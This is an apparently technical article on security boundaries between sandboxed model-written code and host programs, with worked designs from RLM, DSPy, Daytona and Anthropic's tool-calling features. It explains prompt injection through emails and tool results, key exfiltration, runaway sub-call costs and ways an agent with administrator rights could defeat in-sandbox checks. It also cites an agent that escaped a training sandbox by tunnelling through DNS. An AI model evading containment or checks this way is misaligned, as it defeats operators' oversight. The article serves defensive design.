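# Trust boundaries and messages between sandboxed code and its host in language model systems

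## The guest, the host and the model provider

A large language model produces text, which has no other effect unless a program around the model reads it and acts on it. That program now often runs code the model just wrote, usually without anyone having reviewed it. Careful developers therefore confine the code to a sandbox, an environment (a process, a container, a virtual machine or a language runtime) that limits what the code can touch. However, in an informal survey reported in *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), only 26 of 68 users of coding agents were running a sandbox.

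The code inside the sandbox is the guest. It may be a ten-line script or an agent, a program that repeatedly queries a model and carries out what the model proposes. The host, or orchestrator, is the trusted program outside the sandbox that starts the guest, answers its requests and holds the credentials. The model provider is the company or server that runs the model and answers requests to its API, the interface through which other programs call the model. The user wants a task done and usually sees none of these parts.

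A sandbox needs openings so that the guest can receive work and return results. Messages through each opening cross a trust boundary, where data passes from a party that may be hostile to one that acts on it with more authority.

### One task, from request to answer

Suppose the owner of a mail-order shop has 40,000 customer emails in one file and asks an assistant which complaints have become more common since the spring. The host sends the question to the model provider with a description of the file, and the model replies with a Python script. The host creates a sandbox, copies the script and the emails into it, sets a few environment variables (named settings that a program can read when it starts) and runs the script.

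The script sorts most of the emails by keyword. About 900 don't fit any category and need a model's judgement. The script has no network connection or API key, so it makes a host call, which is a request that the host carries out and answers. The broker, the component that receives host calls, checks the request and passes it to the provider. Either the broker or a gateway adds the API key. A gateway is a server between callers and providers that adds credentials, chooses models and applies limits. The model's reply comes back the same way. The script makes another host call to fetch refund records from the shop's database, then prints a table, saves a chart and exits. The host puts the table into a new prompt, and the model uses it to write a paragraph, which the owner reads.

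The host sends code, inputs, files, environment variables, model replies and tool results to the guest. The guest sends back printed output, files, host calls and an exit code, which is a number that indicates whether the program succeeded or failed. If the host runs the script as a function, the guest also sends back a return value.

In this example, the model's code runs in the sandbox, but the model itself does not. Customers' words reach the provider in the host call about the 900 emails, and in any quotes in the table when the host pastes it into a prompt. Both are provider paths, routes by which data from the guest can reach a model provider. They exist even though the guest never had a network connection. When the guest is a whole agent, the loop of prompt and reply runs inside the sandbox, and the agent's model queries become host calls.

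### An unequal relationship

The guest cannot defend itself against its host. The host supplies its files, memory, clock and often its kernel (the core of the operating system), so any test of the host's honesty would run on a system the host controls. *Airlock* (2026) describes an exception that relies on confidential virtual machines, whose memory the hardware shields from the surrounding system, and on attestation, in which a verifier checks measurements of the software that started inside them. Even if the physical machine's operating system is malicious and colludes with the guest, it cannot authorize a new party for the guest to talk to. However, the trusted role moves to a second protected machine, and an attacker who compromises that machine defeats the scheme.

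In the other direction, the host must treat every byte from the guest as if an attacker had chosen it. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a system that runs each job in its own small virtual machine, with a helper program inside to execute commands. The helper is Box's own code, but the host treats it as the attacker's because it runs where the attacker may control everything, including the guest kernel. The host caps each of the helper's messages at 1 MiB, parses the contents strictly and checks file paths itself.

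A safeguard inside the guest offers little protection against a guest with administrator rights. The agents in *Avalon-M1* (2026), a work on reinforcement learning, have a shell with such rights. An inspection run in their sandbox would depend on the shell and standard search tools, which an agent could replace with versions that hide its changes. Uploading a clean checker would not help, because the agent controls the shell that starts it. If grading stopped with an error whenever a safeguard inside the guest broke, an agent could also break the safeguard deliberately and turn every grade into an error. *Coding Agents in KVM* (2026) applies the same reasoning to network rules set inside the guest, which an agent with full rights can switch off, and to access tokens, which an attacker with those rights can steal and use.

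### Trusted senders, hostile content

A trustworthy host can still deliver hostile material. One of the 40,000 emails may contain a paragraph addressed to the model rather than to the shop's staff, and the host will copy it into the sandbox unchanged, like the rest. Similarly, a secure connection to a website verifies which site sent the page, but not who wrote the comments on it.

*LACUNA* (2026), which describes a way to let a model fill gaps in a program, treats the compiler, the runtime and the host program as trusted. It treats the model as untrusted, even though the host program calls it, along with all code the model writes and external content such as files, web pages and tool outputs.

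The same distinction applies to model replies. The host may have excellent grounds to believe that a reply came from the provider, but none to treat it as permission. *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (2026) treats a model's plan as a request for authority, never as an authorization. If a plan names an operation outside the agreed contract, the plan fails and the contract stays unchanged. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, build their runtime on a similar division, in which the model proposes and the host authorizes. Ghosh applies the distinction to the log. Entries for settings and human approvals are labelled "trusted", and entries that Box derived from the guest's traffic "untrusted", so a later reader knows which ones rest on the guest's input.

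### How a guest turns hostile

The hostile email is a case of prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material a model reads so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. The model reads the email and writes a script that serves the attacker. *Sandlock* (2026) distinguishes this danger, which comes from untrusted data, from the danger of untrusted code. A malicious dependency is an example of untrusted code. The model writes a sensible script, but the script loads a published package that contains harmful code. Prasakis mentions a variant in which the model invents a package name and malware exists under that name.

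A model can also act against its instructions when no attacker is involved. According to Ghosh, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that a research agent in a training sandbox had reached an outside chatbot by tunnelling through DNS, the system that turns names into network addresses. The sandbox's network filter did not cover that path. *LACUNA* adds that an honest model may write code that oversteps its bounds by mistake.

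Prasakis calls the reason for an agent's hostility "immaterial to the threat model" and assumes the agent has full privileges inside the sandbox. This seems right for the design of the boundary, because the host receives the same bytes whatever the cause. The cause does matter for defences applied earlier, since screening emails for injected text won't catch a poisoned package. *Airlock* allows for an adversary who controls the agent from the start and for one who takes it over later. Because of the second kind, a run of well-behaved requests doesn't justify relaxing the host's checks.

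### The confused deputy and the reference monitor

The host holds authority that the guest lacks, and it acts at the guest's request. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* named the resulting danger in 1988 and illustrated it with a story from the timesharing company Tymshare about a decade earlier. Users there could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators had given it permission to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the company's billing file. When a user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

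A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Hardy explains why the obvious fixes fail. The compiler could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files and would gain more. It could refuse to write anywhere in the directory, but some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. The problem was that the compiler "serves two masters" and could not specify whose authority it was using for each write. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy's preferred solution is the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler holds a separate one for the statistics file, so file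 names don't need to be checked.

The shop's assistant can have the same problem. If the script asks the host to save the chart under a name the script chooses, and the host opens that file with its own rights, the guest effectively gains the host's access to the shop's accounts. A safer host gives the guest a reference to one output folder and accepts no other save location.

It also helps to know who sent a request. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) observed that in most systems of the day a service function could not determine its caller's identity, and so could not check whether the request was valid. A broker with many guests has the same problem if it identifies them by a name written inside the message.

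The companion volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), proposed the reference monitor as the remedy. In this concept, a mechanism checks every reference by any program to any program, data or device against a list of what the user or program may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely. Anderson assessed a contemporary Honeywell system against these requirements. Its hardware kept a user's program within its own memory, but this check was off while the operating system worked on the user's behalf. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor would have meant verifying it too, and with its supporting software it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, which was far too many.

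The trusted computing base consists of the components that must work correctly for the security claims to hold. Nibaldi (1979), in *Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, defined it as "the totality of access control mechanisms for an operating system" and presented it as an implementation of Anderson's reference monitor. The current official definition, in NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)*, covers all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. In a modern sandbox, this base is large. *Coding Agents in KVM* lists the user, the physical machine, its firmware, the host kernel, the virtualization software and the administration tools. At best, only the top layer could meet Anderson's size requirement. Tracekit Box has about 25,600 lines of code excluding tests, with roughly 3,100 of them in the untrusted helper, and it runs on top of a full host kernel and a virtual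 machine monitor. Ghosh fed malformed data to parts of it, including those that parse addresses, guest messages and returned changes, and found nine faults, which have since been repaired.

### Channels, and which side opens them

The simplest transport is standard input and output, the pair of text streams that a process starts with. The host writes to one and reads from the other, and no service has to listen for connections. However, all code in the process shares the output stream, so the host can't tell a genuine reply from a stray line printed by a library. A container's exec interface lets the host start another command in a running sandbox and collect its output and exit code. Tracekit Box has a similar channel, on which a separate approval program receives the exact command line before the command starts. The program isn't shown any other processes that the command launches.

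Sockets carry longer exchanges, over a network or between programs on one machine. Virtual machine sockets, described in the Linux man page *vsock(7)*, connect a virtual machine to its host independently of the guest's network settings. Tracekit Box relies on them entirely and gives the guest no network card. Network traffic leaving the sandbox, called egress, goes over such a socket to a program on the host, which checks each destination against an allowlist of those the sandbox may contact. A person must approve any destination not on the list. The guest cannot make DNS queries, so it cannot use the route the OpenAI agent took.

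Files are the most convenient channel and perhaps the hardest to guard. SideKernel shares the user's current folder with the guest in both directions, and Prasakis accepts that the agent may read, edit or destroy anything in it. A live shared folder also lets the guest change a file after the host has checked it but before the host uses it. In Ghosh's design, the host instead collects changes as a patch, a list of edits, and applies it only after the virtual machine has stopped. The host parses the patch itself, compares the result with the interpretation produced by the version-control program git, and requires explicit consent for files that control later automation.

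If the host opens every exchange, the guest can only answer, and the host needs no standing service for the guest to probe. If the guest can open one, the host must run a listener, identify the caller and handle any number of requests at any time. Host calls originate with the guest, but the host can still open each exchange by checking an agreed place for them at intervals. In Tracekit Box, the host opens the channel for commands, file transfer and shutdown, while the guest opens one for outbound traffic and another that supplies its start-up settings once and then closes. Each virtual machine has its own sockets, so the host can identify the caller by the channel, which Anderson's service functions could not do.

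A guest's response can be unsafe even when the host starts the exchange. For example, SideKernel automatically makes network ports that open in the guest available on the user's own machine, where a browser may then connect to a malicious service. *Coding Agents in KVM* notes that sharing a clipboard is useful for copying login links but can expose the host's clipboard to the guest.

The isolation technology determines how hard it is for a guest to bypass these channels. Prasakis sorts these technologies by where the boundary lies. Containers share the host's kernel, and according to *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a single kernel vulnerability is enough for an escape. gVisor reduces that exposure by putting a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host's kernel, but this makes workloads somewhat slower. Kata Containers and Firecracker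 run each workload in a light virtual machine with its own kernel. The boundary can also be a language runtime, as with WebAssembly, a portable code format. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025) notes that WebAssembly programs cannot interact with their surroundings by default. None of these technologies inspects the meaning of what passes through a channel the host has deliberately opened.

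### Messages and their checks

| Message | Sender | Who acts on it | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Host, usually on a model's proposal | Guest | That the sandbox's limits are in force first, and that the code contains no credentials |
| Inputs and files | Host | Guest, and any model that reads them | Whether the guest needs them all; whether outsiders wrote parts of them |
| Environment variables | Host | Guest | That they hold no real keys and do not silently change which program runs |
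| Model replies | Model provider, through the host | Guest or host | That any action they propose has separate permission |
| Tool results | Host | Guest, and any model that reads them | Whether this guest may see the data; whether outsiders could have written the text |
| Printed output | Guest | Host, user, and the model if the host puts it in a prompt | Length and control characters; that the host treats it as data and never as instructions |
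| Exit code | Guest | Host | Independent evidence of success; that a failure does not switch off a later check |
| Return values | Guest | Host | Type, size and range, with a parser that cannot execute what it reads |
| Files | Guest | Host, user and later automation | Path, links to other locations and size; whether another program will run them |
| Host calls | Guest | Broker, then a tool or the model provider | Which guest is calling, judged by the channel; whether it may perform this operation on this object; number and cost |

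## Recursive language models: generated code that queries a model

In the mail-order example, a script queried a model about 900 emails that the script couldn't sort by keyword. A recursive language model routinely works this way. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) proposed the method for inputs too long for a model to read at once. A model's context window limits the number of tokens (word fragments) in a prompt, and answers tend to get worse well before the window is full.

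The host therefore stores the long input outside the prompt, as a variable in a REPL (read-eval-print loop), here a Python session that keeps its variables from one piece of code to the next. It also adds a function for querying a model. It sends the root model, which directs the work, a short description of the variable, giving its length, its opening characters and how to access parts of it. The root model replies with code. The host runs the code, adds it and a shortened record of its printed output to the history, and requests the next piece. This repeats until the code sets a variable called Final, whose value becomes the answer.

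Most implementations call the query function `llm_query()`. It takes a prompt and returns the model's reply, both as strings. Code can call it in a loop, like any other function, so a few lines can send a model each of the shop's 40,000 emails, or each of the about 800 million pairs of emails. Zhang and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important difference from agents that must write out every request to a sub-agent in full, because the length of those agents' output limits how much they can delegate.

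The same feature removes a natural limit on the host's spending. If each turn adds *c* tokens to a context window of *K* tokens, the root model gets at most *K/c* turns, but each turn can start any number of sub-calls. Zhang and colleagues name "exploding sub-call costs" as a problem for future work. Their costs varied widely even without an attacker. In one test, GPT-5 with two levels of recursion had to label a long list of questions and combine the results, at an average cost of $1.10 per task with a standard deviation of $3.25.

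### Four ways to carry the call

`llm_query()` looks like a local function, but a program with access to a model has to handle each call. RLM, the library that accompanies the paper, can run generated code in the host's own process, in a Docker container or on a rented cloud machine. DSPy, a Python framework for building programs around language models, has its own implementation, which uses a WebAssembly interpreter by default. Daytona, a cloud sandbox provider, publishes a replacement for that interpreter.

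| Design | Who opens the connection | What carries the prompt | Where the provider key is |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLM, local | Guest | A socket to the host's model handler | In the process that runs the guest |
| RLM, Docker | Guest | HTTP to a proxy on the host | On the host, outside the container |
| DSPy, default | Host, by starting the interpreter | The interpreter's standard input and output | In the host's process |
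| Daytona | Host, by polling | HTTP to a queue inside the sandbox | In a settings file on the host |

### Inside the host's own process

*LocalREPL* is the RLM library's default environment. The host runs the generated code in its own process with Python's built-in `exec()` function. When the code calls `llm_query()`, the function opens a connection to the library's model handler, which queries the provider and returns the reply.

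This design has no real trust boundary. The environment blocks six built-in functions, including `eval` and `exec`, but leaves `open` available and shares the host's memory. A hostile script could read whatever the host can read, including the provider key. With the key, the script could query the provider directly, so an attacker would have little reason to forge a request to the handler. An attacker who obtained the key could also keep spending from another machine after the run ended, and the library would not count those calls.

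According to the RLM project page, the local environment is "generally safe" but unsuitable for production, and running code on the same machine can cause problems when malicious users can influence the prompts. The second warning is more useful here because strangers wrote the shop's emails, so even a trial run on the owner's laptop would expose the key to them.

### A container and a listening proxy

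In RLM's *DockerREPL*, the host starts a small HTTP proxy on a random port and runs the code in a container. `llm_query()` sends its prompt to the proxy through a special hostname that Docker resolves to the host's address. The proxy forwards the prompt to the model handler and returns the reply, so the API key never enters the container.

However, the host now has to listen for requests, and any code in the container can send them to the proxy, even without calling `llm_query()`. A random port doesn't replace a password, because there are fewer than 65,536 ports and code can try them all. If several containers run on one machine, the host needs a separate secret or channel for each to tell them apart, which is the caller-identity problem that Anderson described in 1972. In RLM's *REPL Environments*, the function also takes an optional model name, so a script could increase the cost by requesting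 an expensive model unless the host restricts the choice.

The proxy may not be the container's only connection to the outside. RLM installs two packages in the container when it starts, which normally requires network access, and the documented procedure doesn't remove this access afterwards. Unless the operator restricts outbound traffic, a hostile script could bypass the proxy and send its data to other servers.

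The container also shares a temporary folder with the host. RLM saves the script's variables there with dill, an extension of Python's pickle format. Loading a pickle file can run code hidden in it, so only the container should load the saved state.

RLM's project page describes the container as "fully isolated from the host", but its guide to environments classes Docker as non-isolated. The guide's classification is safer to follow because a container shares the host's kernel.

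### An interpreter with two pipes

DSPy's host starts Deno, a JavaScript runtime with its own permission system, as a separate process. Deno loads Pyodide, a version of Python compiled to WebAssembly, and the generated code runs there. The source of DSPy's interpreter shows that the host writes a message with the code and an ID number to Deno's standard input, then reads Deno's standard output line by line. Neither side opens a network port. When the generated code calls `llm_query()`, a stub in the interpreter writes a `tool_call` message. The host runs the real function, which queries the model, and writes back the reply. Deno returns the code's result in another message with the original ID.

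The host ends the session if the ID is wrong, the result is malformed or too many unrecognized lines arrive. These checks catch accidents better than attacks, because a hostile script might control the process that receives the ID. The same is probably true of Docs.rs' *codewhale-tui 0.8.47*, which also carries model requests over these streams. It marks each request with a random session identifier so that the host won't mistake ordinary printed text for a request, but hostile code in the same process might be able to find the identifier.

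An attacker gains little from forgery here, though, because a forged `tool_call` can only request what the script could have requested by calling the function, and a forged result is an answer the script could have submitted anyway.

A script can plausibly take over the interpreter. Pydantic's developers archived a similar runner, *MCP Run Python*, in January 2026 because they had found no safe way to run Python in Pyodide at reasonable speed. They explain in their notice that Python code in Pyodide can run any JavaScript, and so can do whatever the surrounding runtime can do. They add that Deno has no good way to limit memory use, and that neither Pyodide nor Deno was designed as a sandbox for untrusted code. The server that offered the project's tools ran in the same JavaScript environment as the guest, and OSV's vulnerability record *PYSEC-2026-2628* describes how a guest could replace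 those tools with malicious versions. In DSPy the real tools are in the host's Python process, so a guest that controls the JavaScript runtime can change only the stubs.

Deno's permissions determine what such a guest can read. By default, the generated code has no access to the host's files, network or environment variables, although developers can allow particular paths and sites. However, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1318* (2026) reports that versions up to 3.0.3 did not properly restrict file reads. Miggo's *CVE-2025-12695* traces the fault to a read permission without a list of paths, which in Deno grants access to the whole filesystem. The developers replaced it with an explicit list and added a test that tries to read a file outside it. Before the fix, a script could read a key stored in a file and, even without network access, pass the contents out through `llm_query()` or its printed output.

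### A remote sandbox that the host polls

With Daytona's interpreter, the generated code runs in a sandbox on a cloud machine. The host starts a small web server inside the sandbox and adds wrapper functions to the Python session. When the code calls `llm_query()`, the wrapper posts the prompt to this server and waits. The server queues the prompt. The host regularly polls the server, collects the prompt, queries the model and posts the reply, which the server returns to the code. The code needs neither the model provider key nor the Daytona account key, and both stay on the host.

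The server that Daytona calls a broker runs inside the sandbox, on the guest's side of the trust boundary, where a hostile script may be able to alter it. Its checks therefore cannot be trusted, and the host's polling loop is the first place where a check is reliable.

A hostile script could put any prompt in the queue or change the replies on their way back. Changing replies would affect only the script itself and give it no new abilities. The script cannot read the host's files or memory through this channel. When the host polls, it should apply the usual size limit and strict parsing to the answer, set a timeout, and refuse redirects. The sandbox's network settings, not the bridge, determine whether the script can also reach the internet.

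### Polling or listening

RLM uses the same arrangement for sandboxes from Modal, another cloud provider, because a Modal sandbox can't connect directly to the host. The host polls every 100 milliseconds.

Polling also has the security advantages of any channel that only the host opens, since the guest has no port on the host to probe. However, a request waits about 50 milliseconds on average before the host collects it. Over 500 sequential calls, this adds 25 seconds, which is small compared with the model's response time. The host also sends 600 polls a minute even when there is nothing to collect.

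Some exposure remains because the listening port is now in the sandbox. RLM reaches the port through an encrypted tunnel. The tunnel also needs access control, because encryption alone would not stop an outsider who could connect to it from reading prompts or supplying false replies.

DSPy uses pipes, which need neither kind of port but only connect processes on one machine. For most applications, the choice between polling and listening probably matters less than where the key is kept and which program counts the calls.

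### What a string can still do

A guest with a network connection to a provider could call any operation in the provider's API, name any model, set any parameter and present its own key. DSPy's `llm_query()` lets the guest supply only text, and the host chooses the model, key and settings. Pydantic's documentation for Monty, the interpreter it is building to replace the archived runner, describes the same principle, with an example in which a function runs on the host and the sandbox "saw only its return value".

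It matters that the value is a plain string, because a file name in a string has no effect until a program acts on it. Debian's *CVE-2026-72742* describes a fault in DSPy 3.3.0b1, a test release that could convert parts of a model's reply into image or audio objects. If a field that should have identified an image named a local file, the host read the file and put its contents into an outgoing prompt. This made DSPy a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

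The guest can still send a great deal of data to the provider. According to DSPy's documentation, one `llm_query()` call can carry about 500,000 characters. With the default limit of 50 calls, a single run could send about 25 million. The shop's owner should assume that anything in the sandbox may reach the provider, and should leave out customer details that the task doesn't need. The data goes to a company the owner has chosen, unless the provider's API offers a way to pass it on.

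Returned text can also steer the root model. Suppose one of the emails contains a prompt injection. The script sends the email to a second model for classification, and the reply repeats the injected text. The script prints the reply, and the host copies the output into the root model's next prompt. The root model then writes its next code from a prompt that contains the attacker's text, even though every component has worked as designed. By default, DSPy's *RLM* module passes on up to 10,000 characters of output per turn. Zhang and colleagues' design shows the root model only a short prefix of the output, which limits how much text an attacker can insert, but one sentence may be enough to steer the model.

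The damage depends on what else the code can call. If it has only `llm_query()` and a function for submitting the answer, the attacker can cause a wrong answer, send data to the provider or waste money. DSPy also lets developers add functions that the guest can call and that run on the host. If one of them issued refunds, the attacker's email might lead to a payment. If the model behind `llm_query()` can browse the web, the code could reach the internet through it, even though the function accepts only text. The simplest precaution is to give that model no tools.

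### The bill for one novel

Daytona's demonstration shows how much a script could spend. It loads the 117 chapters of *The Count of Monte Cristo* and asks for a record of five characters' changing wealth. The developer allows 500 sub-calls and 40 turns of the main loop. (The example uses an older DSPy name for the limit on turns.)

The cost of the sub-calls is

*cost = N × (T_in × p_in + T_out × p_out)*

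where *N* is the number of calls, *T_in* and *T_out* are the input and output tokens per call, and *p_in* and *p_out* are the prices per token. The following figures are assumptions. A chapter takes 5,500 tokens and an ordinary reply 500. A hostile script fills each prompt to 500,000 characters, or 125,000 tokens at four characters per token, and gets replies of 8,000 tokens. The cheap model costs $0.25 per million input tokens, the rate implied by Zhang and colleagues' estimate for GPT-5-mini, and $2 per million output tokens. The expensive model costs $3 and $15.

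| Run | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call per chapter | 117 | 643,500 | 58,500 | $0.28 | $2.81 |
| Every call filled | 500 | 62.5 million | 4 million | $23.63 | $247.50 |

The root model's own calls would add about $11 with the expensive model, bringing the total to nearly $259. This assumes a first prompt of 3,000 tokens and 40 turns that each add 4,000 tokens to the history, 1,500 of them written by the model. It also includes the extra call that DSPy makes when the loop ends without an answer.

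The hostile run's sub-calls cost 88 times as much as the ordinary run's, though there are only about four times as many. Most of the difference comes from the length of the prompts and replies, which a limit on calls doesn't restrict. DSPy's documentation describes the 500,000 characters as a capacity but doesn't mention a check that enforces it. If the expensive model accepted a million tokens per prompt, the input alone could cost $1,500. The host should limit tokens or money as well as calls.

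Lowering the call limit to DSPy's default of 50 also reduces the worst-case bill for sub-calls to $24.75, and the script could still cover the book by putting three chapters in each of 39 prompts. However, DSPy resets the count at the start of every run, so someone who can trigger 100 runs at the original setting could run up a $24,750 bill for sub-calls. The operator therefore also needs a spending limit for the whole account, at the gateway or the provider.

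### Why the host must count the calls

The guest can change a counter kept inside the sandbox. In Daytona's design, the wrapper functions are also in the sandbox. If they did the counting, a hostile script could avoid it by putting prompts directly in the queue.

DSPy counts calls in the host function that queries the model, so a request that goes through the bridge can't avoid the counter. A companion function, `llm_query_batched()`, accepts a list of prompts, and DSPy counts each prompt separately so that a list of a thousand doesn't count as one call. Once the code reaches the limit, the host returns an error that encourages the root model to finish the task in ordinary Python. A hostile script can ignore the error, but it gets no more replies from the model.

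The host should also count each call against the budget before it sends the prompt, because calls may run at the same time. DSPy runs up to eight calls from a batch at once. If a host checked the total before each call but updated it only after the reply, several calls could pass the check when the budget had room for only one. Daytona's *Build deep Recursive Language Models* describes a system that checks a whole batch against the remaining budget before starting any of it.

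In that system, the code can start sub-agents, which have their own sandboxes and can start more agents. Daytona limits the entire run to 50 sandboxes and one hour. Each agent has at most 50 turns, so the agents together can take at most 2,500. If each agent instead had its own limit of 50 sub-agents, the three levels below the root could contain 50 + 2,500 + 125,000 = 127,550 agents. In Daytona's demonstration, the root agent and its sub-agents started 40 agents to search a software library for unfinished work, and the run took a little over five minutes.

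Only a program that receives every agent's requests can enforce a shared limit. A single sandbox couldn't do so even if its code made no attempt to evade the limit, because it has no record of the calls made from the other sandboxes. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* likewise describes a controller that manages recursion from outside the environment that executes the code.

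## Claude's programmatic tool calling and Managed Agents

In the designs above, the developer's program both started the sandbox and answered the guest's host calls. Anthropic's programmatic tool calling feature for its Claude models divides this work. The code that Claude writes runs in a container on Anthropic's servers. When the code needs the developer's data, it calls a function, and the developer's program carries out the request on another machine.

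A tool is an operation, such as a database search, that a program offers to a model. The developer's program runs the tools and holds the passwords they need. Anthropic's API starts the guest and acts as the broker for the guest's host calls. The developer and Anthropic therefore each own part of the host, and the developer has to trust Anthropic's part.

### Four requests for 20 employees

Anthropic's documentation for the feature, *Programmatic tool calling*, gives the example of checking which of 20 employees have gone over budget. A longer version in Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) uses three tools that list a department's members, fetch an employee's expenses for a quarter, and look up the budget for a job level.

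The developer's program first sends the API the question and a definition of each tool. The definition's `allowed_callers` field specifies what may call the tool. The default, `direct`, is for ordinary tool calls, in which the model names a tool in its reply and reads the result before it continues. For this task, the developer instead enters the name of the code execution tool. The field can also list both.

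Claude writes a Python script in which each tool is available as a function, and the API runs the script in a container. The script starts by calling the function that lists the department's members. Execution pauses, and the API returns a response to the developer's program with a `tool_use` block containing the tool's name, the arguments, an ID for the call and a `caller` field. This field has the type `direct` in an ordinary call, but here it identifies the code execution tool and includes the ID of the run that made the call. The response also includes the script and the container's ID.

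The developer's program looks up the team and sends the list back in a `tool_result` block. The same request must include the conversation so far, the tool definitions and the container's ID. The message with the result can't contain any other text, presumably because the model isn't running then to read it. The API passes the result to the script, which continues from the line where it stopped.

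The script next requests the budgets for all job levels, and then the expenses of all 20 employees. It starts the calls in each group together, so the API can send the group in one response, and the developer's program must answer the whole group in one message. The developer's program therefore makes four requests, one with the question and three with results. Finally, the script adds up the expenses and prints the names of the two or three people who exceeded their budgets. Claude reads this output and writes the answer.

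The developer's program opens every connection, so it needs no listening port, like a host that polls its sandbox.

### What the model doesn't read

| Data | Developer's program | Script | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | Yes | Only what Claude copies into the script | Yes |
| Password for the expense system | Yes | No | No |
| List of 20 employees | Yes | Yes | No |
| Budgets by job level | Yes | Yes | No |
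| More than 2,000 expense items | Yes | Yes | No |
| Names and totals of those over budget | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic designed the feature mainly to save tokens. In the budget example, it estimates that the feature cuts the data Claude reads from 200 KB to 1 KB. In *Programmatic tool calling (PTC)*, Navid (2025) logged a similar task with eight employees, which took 110,473 tokens with ordinary tool calls. When the calls were programmatic, the response that relayed all eight requests for expenses used no tokens, because the model didn't run.

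The savings depend on the task. On a benchmark with 75 project-management tools, Anthropic measured about 38% fewer billed input tokens with the same accuracy. On another benchmark, where the model made only one or two calls per turn, the feature raised costs by about 8%.

Programmatic tool calling also has a security benefit, because Claude never reads a prompt injection in an employee's expense note unless the script prints it. But because no model reads the intermediate results, an obviously strange one is less likely to be noticed before the script acts on it.

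The "No" entries in the last column refer only to the model's context window. Anthropic still receives all 2,000 expense items, which pass through its API into its container. It may retain container data for up to 30 days, and the feature isn't eligible for Anthropic's zero-data-retention arrangement. A developer who can't send the raw records to Anthropic should filter them before returning a result.

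### Arguments from code that has read hostile data

The developer's program can rely on the `caller` field because the API adds it outside the container, but the arguments come from code that may have read hostile data. A script might copy a merchant's name from one tool's result into a database query for another tool. If the name contains database commands and the script doesn't separate data from commands, the database may run them. An injected instruction in earlier output could also have led Claude to write a hostile script.

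The main example in the documentation is a tool that accepts any SQL query. A program that ran such queries with an administrator's account would be a confused deputy with access to the whole database. An account that can only read the tables it needs would limit the damage. The expense tool in the budget example is safer still, because it accepts only an employee's ID and a quarter. Its developer must still check that the person who asked the question is allowed to see that employee's expenses.

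Anthropic's strict mode makes a model's arguments fit the tool's declared format, but it doesn't work with programmatic calls, so the developer's program has to check types and ranges itself. The program should probably also check the `caller` field before it runs a sensitive tool, because Anthropic says Claude is "guided" to call a tool in the way `allowed_callers` specifies, which doesn't guarantee that the API will refuse any other call.

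Navid advises developers to let code call a tool only if the tool is safe to run repeatedly. The expense tool meets this condition, but a tool that issues refunds may not. A short loop could request hundreds of refunds before the model runs again. Anthropic counts each call separately towards its rate limits, but those limits don't depend on how much money a call can move.

### Results that the script may run

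The script has a similar problem with the results it receives, which are strings that can contain anything, including code. Anthropic warns developers to validate results that include outside data, because a script that interprets them as code could allow code injection. The scripts in the documentation use Python's `json.loads()`, which reads structured data without executing it.

However, Claude writes a new script for each task and may choose a less careful method. The developer's program could inspect the script before answering its first call, but finding every unsafe use of a string in arbitrary Python code is difficult. It is easier to return structured data and describe its format in the tool's definition, as Anthropic recommends for other reasons, so that Claude has little reason to improvise a parser.

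If hostile text ran as code, the container would limit what that code could reach. According to Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, the container has no internet access and can read files only in its own workspace. The hostile code could still call any tool the developer had made available to scripts, with any arguments, and print text for Claude to read. As with the extra functions in DSPy, the damage would depend mostly on which tools the developer had made available.

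Error messages need the same care as results. In *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) analyse systems in which models call tools through code. They assume that an attacker controls both tool outputs and error messages, and they trust the sandbox only if its isolation works correctly. Many systems show the model an error's exact text so that it can repair its script, which lets the attacker influence the next script. In the budget example, if an error quoted an expense note and the script printed that error, the note's text could enter Claude's context. Short, fixed error messages avoid this.

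### Late replies and old containers

If the developer's program doesn't answer a call within about four minutes, the script receives a timeout error. Claude reads the error and typically tries again. Retrying a search is harmless, but a slow refund might go through after the timeout, and the second attempt would then pay the customer twice. A tool that changes anything should therefore recognize repeated requests. Each retry is a new call with a new ID, so the developer should identify repeats by something like the order number.

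Each piece of Python code also has a 90-second limit. Waiting for a tool presumably doesn't count towards it, because otherwise no call could wait for four minutes.

By default, each new request gets a new container. Anthropic saves a container's state after about five minutes without activity, and a request with the container's ID can restore it within 30 days of the container's creation. The API also reports an expiry time for the container, but a tool call times out before then, so a program that treats the expiry time as the deadline for answering the call will answer too late. If a developer reuses one container for several customers, one customer's script could read files left by another's.

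### Managed Agents and the single container

With programmatic tool calling, the developer still has to write the program that sends requests to the model and runs the tools. Anthropic's Managed Agents service runs this program too, for tasks that may take hours. (The two can't currently be combined: Managed Agents doesn't support programmatic tool calling.)

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, published in April 2026, explains how the service developed. The service has three main parts. The session is a log of everything that has happened. The harness is the program that calls Claude and directs its tool calls, so it acts as the host. The sandbox is where Claude runs code and edits files. At first, Anthropic's engineers put all three in one container, which made file access fast and meant they didn't have to design channels between the parts.

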